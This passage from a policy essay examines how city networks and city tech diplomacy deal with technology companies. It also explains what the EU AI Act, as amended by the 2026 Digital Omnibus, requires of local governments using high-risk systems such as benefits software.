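In their introduction to the 2025 monograph, Martinez and Galceran-Vercher are sceptical of city networks' long-standing claim that they can cooperate where states cannot. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western cities largely followed their national governments in condemning the invasion, and cut ties with Russian cities. Chinese cities and many large cities in India, Iran, Africa and Southeast Asia did not take sides. States have also supported city networks. The Russian government backed an association of BRICS+ cities that Kazan launched in 2024, and the Iranian government helped establish the Tehran-based Asian Mayors Forum.

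The editors conclude that cities are forming blocs that increasingly match national alliances. This is a rather discouraging answer to the question Galceran-Vercher left open in 2023. If cities follow their governments on war, cities in authoritarian states are unlikely to defy theirs on surveillance, which directly affects the state's control at home.

The US State Department created a unit in 2022 to work with mayors and governors on foreign policy. In their chapter, Marissa Jordan and Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, report that the government has since dismantled such offices and threatened to cut some cities' federal funding. They also see an opportunity, because cities can maintain international contacts when national policy changes.

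Private funding of city networks raises another problem. Devon Cantwell-Chavez and Marielle Papin studied how these networks are financed, using documents and interviews with staff, member cities and funders. Most networks still rely mainly on public money, but private funders have become more important over the past 20 years. The largest example is C40, a climate network of 97 cities with almost 400 staff. In 2022 it spent $56.4 million and received $31 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies. Its three main funders have seats on its board, which Michael Bloomberg chairs, but C40 staff insisted that the mayors make the decisions. Cantwell-Chavez and Papin conclude that both cities and funders influence the network, and that it influences them in turn.

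Private funding can also end quickly. The Rockefeller Foundation started 100 Resilient Cities in 2013 and ended it in 2019, after a change in the foundation's leadership. Funders generally prefer to pay for short projects rather than permanent staff, which the Coalition lacks. Membership fees would leave it freer to choose its subjects. That freedom matters more to a digital rights network than to most others, because it would find it hard to confront technology companies if it took large sums from them.

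### City tech diplomacy

Cities can also approach the companies themselves. City tech diplomacy is a city's organised representation of its interests to technology companies and in international discussions of technology. It overlaps with several other activities:

| Activity | Whom the city mainly deals with | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| City diplomacy | Foreign cities, states, international organisations | To advance the city's interests on any subject |
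| Science diplomacy | Researchers and universities abroad | To share research and use it in policy |
| Investment promotion | Companies and investors | To attract money and jobs |
| Lobbying | Legislators and officials | To change a particular law or decision |
| City tech diplomacy | Technology companies and international forums | To influence how technology affects the city |

The distinctions matter because each activity needs different skills and a different measure of success. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Towards a new technology foreign policy line in Spain and the EU* argues that science diplomacy cannot address issues such as digital human rights or the regulation of large technology companies. In practice, cities often combine these activities, and CIDOB acknowledges in a 2021 briefing that cities' science diplomacy is hard to separate from attracting talent and investment.

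National governments developed the role of tech envoy. In 2017 Denmark appointed Casper Klynge as the first national ambassador to the technology industry, to build direct ties with companies such as Apple, Facebook and Google. Klynge argued that these companies had more global influence than many countries, according to Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017). A later Danish ambassador told Tech Monitor that the job was to represent the values and opinions of Danes to the industry (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2023). Every EU member state and the EU itself have since appointed tech envoys, according to Bicchi's *The rise of the tech envoy*.

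Amsterdam, Barcelona and London have also appointed tech ambassadors, according to Digital Watch's *Cities take on tech giants in a new diplomatic arena*. The ambassadors discuss matters such as data sharing, digital infrastructure and the effects of ride-hailing platforms and AI on residents. Digital Watch does not name them or say when they were appointed, so it is weak evidence that Amsterdam and London have appointed any.

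Barcelona's case is better documented. In 2018 the city adopted a strategy for science and technology diplomacy. SciTech DiploHub, a non-profit partnership, carries it out, and its chief executive, Alexis Roig, is also the city's Chief Science and Tech Envoy, according to TWAS's *Science diplomats as knowledge brokers*. Its backers include the city council, universities, start-ups and corporations. It connects scientists who trained in Barcelona, organises events abroad and runs courses, so its work looks closer to science diplomacy and promotion than to bargaining with companies. Roig co-wrote the 2021 CIDOB briefing, which presents Barcelona's strategy as the first comprehensive one in any city.

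### What a city can bargain with

An envoy can learn about a company's plans early, explain the city's position and bring the right departments to a meeting. To bargain, however, the city needs something the company wants. It can offer or withhold contracts, municipal data, places to test products and, where the law allows, permits to use streets or land. Data centres may give some cities more leverage. Jordan and Klaus point out that Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure, needs local cooperation. The mayor of Abilene, Texas, Stargate's first US location, welcomed the investment.

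Purchasing is probably the most practical of these tools. In March 2018, after US regulators had repealed the federal rules on net neutrality, 11 mayors pledged to buy internet services only from companies that did not block content, slow it down or sell priority for it. Common Dreams (2018) reported that the pledge applied only as far as the law allowed. The mayors could put public pressure on these companies as customers, without an ambassador. San José uses its purchasing power less publicly, by requiring suppliers to fill in a factsheet before they can win a contract.

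There is much less evidence that envoys themselves win concessions. Digital Watch describes no negotiation or agreement. In March 2025 Barcelona's mayor met the president of Microsoft Spain at a trade fair. The city's head of IT and Microsoft's managers for public-sector customers also attended. Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona promotes technological innovation as a means of improving municipal services* (2025) presents the meeting as part of an effort to modernise services. The meeting was ordinary contact between a supplier and a large customer, not a documented negotiation over digital rights.

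One of Digital Watch's three objections to city tech diplomacy is that the two sides are unequal, since technology companies spend tens of millions on lobbying while many cities are short of money. Cities can reply that they don't need to match a company's lobbying budget to refuse its product, and that they can agree on common contract terms. These tactics work only if cities have another supplier, and they cannot replace regulation. According to Nordot, Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, said that even Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with the companies, because that is the EU's responsibility. Cities have even less authority to negotiate such rules.

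Another objection is that cities want the companies' investment and may give way on data or workers' rights to get it. This is the most serious of the three, because Barcelona City Council's economic plan, *The human city. Global ambition*, describes cities as competing for investment. A city could separate the envoy's job from investment promotion and publish a record of meetings with companies. That separation is harder in Barcelona because corporations are among the backers of the envoy's organisation. Minimum terms shared by many cities would also stop a company from using one city's offer to get weaker terms from another, but each city would be tempted to offer slightly less protection than its rivals.

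Digital Watch also warns of "technological solutionism", the belief that technology can solve every problem. An envoy whose contacts are mostly technology companies will hear about many products and perhaps less about alternatives, such as hiring more social workers. The best safeguard is to let the department responsible for a problem and the residents affected by it decide whether they want a technical solution before the envoy discusses terms.

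## What EU and national AI law requires of cities and leaves to them

The EU AI Act is the most important law on algorithms for European cities. This 2024 regulation sets duties according to the risk of a system's use. *European AI Regulation* (Galceran-Vercher, 2024) considers what the Act means for local governments. The briefing draws on a seminar that CIDOB held in September 2024 with support from the Barcelona Metropolitan Area, the joint authority for Barcelona and its neighbouring towns.

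She describes local governments as both "consumers" that use AI and "regulators" that must provide a safe and ethical framework for it within existing law. The first role is clear in the Act, which calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". The European Commission confirms that this includes public authorities.

A city cannot amend EU or national law, so calling it a "regulator" is a stretch. The AI Act harmonises rules across the single market, which leaves even national governments limited room to add their own. The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that they may give workers more protection than the Act does. They may also restrict police use of biometric identification on recorded footage. Both powers belong to states. Cities do not enforce the Act either, since that is mainly the job of national market surveillance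 authorities.

A city can still regulate its own use of AI. It can ban its departments from using systems that the EU AI Act allows, and it can demand more from suppliers and publish more information than the law requires. New York City's hiring law also applies to private employers, but a European city would need national law to give it that power, and its rules would have to be compatible with the Act.

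A city can also become a "provider", which brings heavier duties. The *Article 26* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an online edition of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A city that built its own welfare model, as Amsterdam did, would probably qualify.

### The risk levels in a city

The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk:

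| Risk | Consequence | Urban example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Ban | Building a facial recognition database from street camera footage | In force |
| High | Detailed duties for providers and deployers | Software that assesses benefit claims | Postponed |
| Limited | Duty to inform people | Chatbot on a council website | In force |
| Minimal or none | No duties specific to this level | Map of flood-prone areas | Not applicable |

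The risk level depends on what a system is for, so the same technology can fall under more than one level. Galceran-Vercher's briefing gives chatbots as an example of limited risk, which is correct for a chatbot that tells residents when the library opens. But the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular person's claim. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the caseworker reviews the information.

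The briefing also covers traffic systems in too little detail. The high-risk category includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as transport. A 2026 amendment excludes software used solely for efficiency or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that shortens waiting times at traffic lights may therefore fall outside the category, but not if a fault could turn two conflicting lights green.

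Barcelona's social services algorithm, which suggests forms of support, is a borderline case. The Commission leaves out systems that use anonymised data to match people with suitable services, but includes those that influence who receives a service. The algorithm's classification would depend largely on how social workers use its suggestions.

### A town buys benefits software

If a town uses software to read applications for housing assistance and recommend which to approve, that software is high-risk under the Act, even if an official takes every final decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that public authorities use to "evaluate the eligibility of natural persons for essential public assistance benefits and services", as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission's examples also include software that only flags applications for a fraud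 check, much as Amsterdam's Smart Check selected them for investigation.

A program that only applies income limits written by officials would probably not count as AI, because the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* requires an AI system to infer from its input how to generate its output. Towns unsure how to classify a system can consult the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026 according to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), but guidelines do not bind the courts.

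When the town buys the software, the provider has most of the technical duties. It must document the system, examine its data for bias and supply instructions. The town must check that the system is in the EU database of high-risk systems and may not use it if it isn't listed, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Neither Article 26 nor Article 27 gives the town a right to audit the software, so the town would have to secure that right in the contract.

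Before using the system for the first time, the town must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires the assessment to cover:

- how the town will use the system in its procedures
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how staff will oversee the system
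- what the town will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The town sends the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment if circumstances change. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one carried out by the provider.

Galceran-Vercher's briefing overstates how broad and strict this duty is. She writes that high-risk systems must undergo the assessment before deployment, but Article 27 exempts systems used in critical infrastructure and applies mainly to public bodies and private providers of public services. She also infers that local governments will have to check algorithms and data for bias, ideally at regular intervals. That would be good practice, but Article 27 requires a description of risks, not a statistical test. A town could complete the assessment carefully and still miss the kind of bias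 that appeared in Amsterdam's pilot.

The town must then register itself and its use of the system in the EU database, as the law firm Steptoe explains. The entry must include a summary of the impact assessment. Because the database mainly covers the uses in Annex III, a city that wants to tell residents about its other algorithms still needs its own register. The Commission's trial version of the database had 22 entries in August 2026, some of them evidently tests, such as "VisionAI 3000" from an organisation called "TestPTS".

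Once the software is running, the town must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who needs a manager's permission each time they depart from a recommendation would hardly have the necessary authority. The town must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the town has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authority.

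Applicants have a right to know that the town uses a high-risk system in their case, even if the system only assists the decision. The notice does not include the reasons for rejecting a claim, but if such a decision significantly affects applicants, Article 86 gives them a separate right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

### What applies in December 2026

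The town does not have to do most of this yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. The main dates for cities are now:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, and staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
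| Ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including benefits software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The law firm Cobalt stresses that the delay does not cover the transparency duties. The Omnibus weakened the duty on staff knowledge. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

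Article 49, on registration, has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but not the section containing that article. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the town's own duty to comply with Article 49, so registration probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

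The EU's main reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management.

If a supplier puts a software product on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, provided the design does not change significantly. A town that bought a copy in 2029 would not have to comply until August 2030. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early and avoid significant design changes.

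Until these dates, a city's own rules matter more. Data protection law already applies to the benefits software and may require its own impact assessment, but a town that also wants the AI Act's safeguards has to adopt them voluntarily, which it can do by writing them into the contract now.

### What cities asked for

Cities tried to influence the Act before it became law. Galceran-Vercher reports in her 2023 paper that Eurocities, which then had over 200 members in 38 countries, responded to the Commission's first plans in early 2020. After the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, Eurocities organised discussions among its members, submitted amendments and wrote to the MEPs in charge of the text.

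The final Act meets some of the cities' requests:

| What cities wanted | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A broad definition of AI | Covers many techniques, but only systems that infer their outputs |
| Rules based on risk, with bans on unacceptable uses | Both included |
| A full ban on mass biometric data collection in public spaces until respect for human rights could be verified | Bans on some uses only |
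| Local representatives in the EU's working group on AI | Attention to local authorities' needs in Commission guidelines, but no seat on the board of national representatives |
| Better alignment with data protection law | Towns may reuse parts of their data protection assessment |

Biometrics is where the Act falls furthest short of what cities wanted, which was a ban. The Act prohibits real-time remote identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions, and the untargeted collection of facial images from cameras. It generally treats other remote biometric identification as high-risk. Police may search recorded footage for a suspect in a specific crime, but they usually need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours.

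The cities' successes are weak evidence of their influence. The Commission had already proposed the risk levels and broad definition that they supported. The option to reuse data protection assessments is closer to a concession, but it came in 2026 as part of a general effort to reduce paperwork for both companies and public bodies.

Eurocities also asked for more money for digital skills in local government. The amended Act obliges the Commission and national governments to support training, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, but sets aside no money for towns.

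### Can small administrations comply?

Many local governments lack people who understand either the law or the technology. Experts have warned that if only large organisations can meet the requirements, many small companies will break them. Galceran-Vercher's briefing applies this warning to local governments. A town with one IT officer might fill in the impact assessment without understanding the system, or use it without telling anyone.

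Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes in the Omnibus are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the delay has given people more time but hasn't solved the problem. This is largely true for towns, because several of the new concessions, including simpler technical documentation, are for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission's AI Office does have to develop a questionnaire template that towns can use for the impact assessment.

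Galceran-Vercher would rather improve implementation than reopen the debate on whether to regulate. She recommends practical tools, training, and alliances with digital rights groups such as Xnet. She also says supervisory bodies, such as Spain's AI supervision agency, should give local governments technical help and guidance designed for them. She adds that public administrations may sometimes do well to accept the reasonable risks of digital change.

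Help from supervisors is the most promising of these ideas, because one good model assessment could serve hundreds of towns that buy the same product. But under the Act, national authorities "may" give guidance but are not required to, and small companies are again a priority. Delays in setting up national authorities were also one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. A town may also hesitate to admit its difficulties to a body that can take action against it, though separate advisory and enforcement teams would help.

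Accepting reasonable risk is harder to defend for benefits software, because applicants suffer the harm from a risk the town chose to take. *Recital 58*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes people who apply for essential benefits as typically dependent on them and in a vulnerable position in relation to the authorities. Applicants in a small town have the same rights as those in Barcelona but are less likely to find a local journalist or organisation to investigate on their behalf. From this point of view, a town that cannot supervise the software should not use it, since the Act does not oblige anyone to automate benefit decisions.

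The two positions are easier to reconcile if each duty is considered separately. Shared templates and assessments can reduce the paperwork without much loss to residents. A town can tell applicants about the system in one sentence of a letter, so lack of capacity does not justify leaving it out. Competent oversight is expensive, but it protects applicants most directly, and a town should include its cost when deciding whether the software is worth buying.

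### Four scenarios for 2035

The briefing also presents four scenarios for how AI might be governed in 2035. Galceran-Vercher reviewed earlier forecasting exercises and then built the scenarios on two axes. The first is accessibility, meaning how easily organisations can develop and use AI. The second is the geopolitical context, which ranges from broad agreement on rules to fragmentation.

| Scenario | Rules and access | What it would mean for cities |
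|---|---|---|
| Sustainable AI | Global agreement on ethics and standards; high access | Safer systems and more public trust, but cities need money and skills for audits and certification |
| Wild AI | Competing rules, loosely applied; high access | More cyberattacks and threats to residents' rights, so local safeguards matter more |
| Limited AI | Agreement on technical standards but not on ethics; low access | Large companies dominate, and cities find fewer products that suit local needs |
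| Isolated AI | Fragmented rules, even within Europe; low access | Cities neither regulate nor invest, and companies decide which systems to develop |

Galceran-Vercher stresses that the scenarios are aids to discussion, not predictions, and she gives no probabilities. She considers Sustainable AI the most favourable for cities. Capacity would still be a problem, however, because cities would have more checks to carry out. In Isolated AI, Europe's failure to implement the AI Act properly is part of the problem. The 16-month postponement of 2026 makes such a failure easier to imagine but does not yet amount to one.

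The scenarios are most useful for testing decisions that cities have to make now. A town choosing benefits software could ask whether it could change supplier if a few companies came to dominate the market, as in Limited AI. It could also ask whether its own contract and procedures would protect applicants if the Act were poorly enforced, as in Isolated AI. If the answer to either question is no, the town can change the contract before signing.
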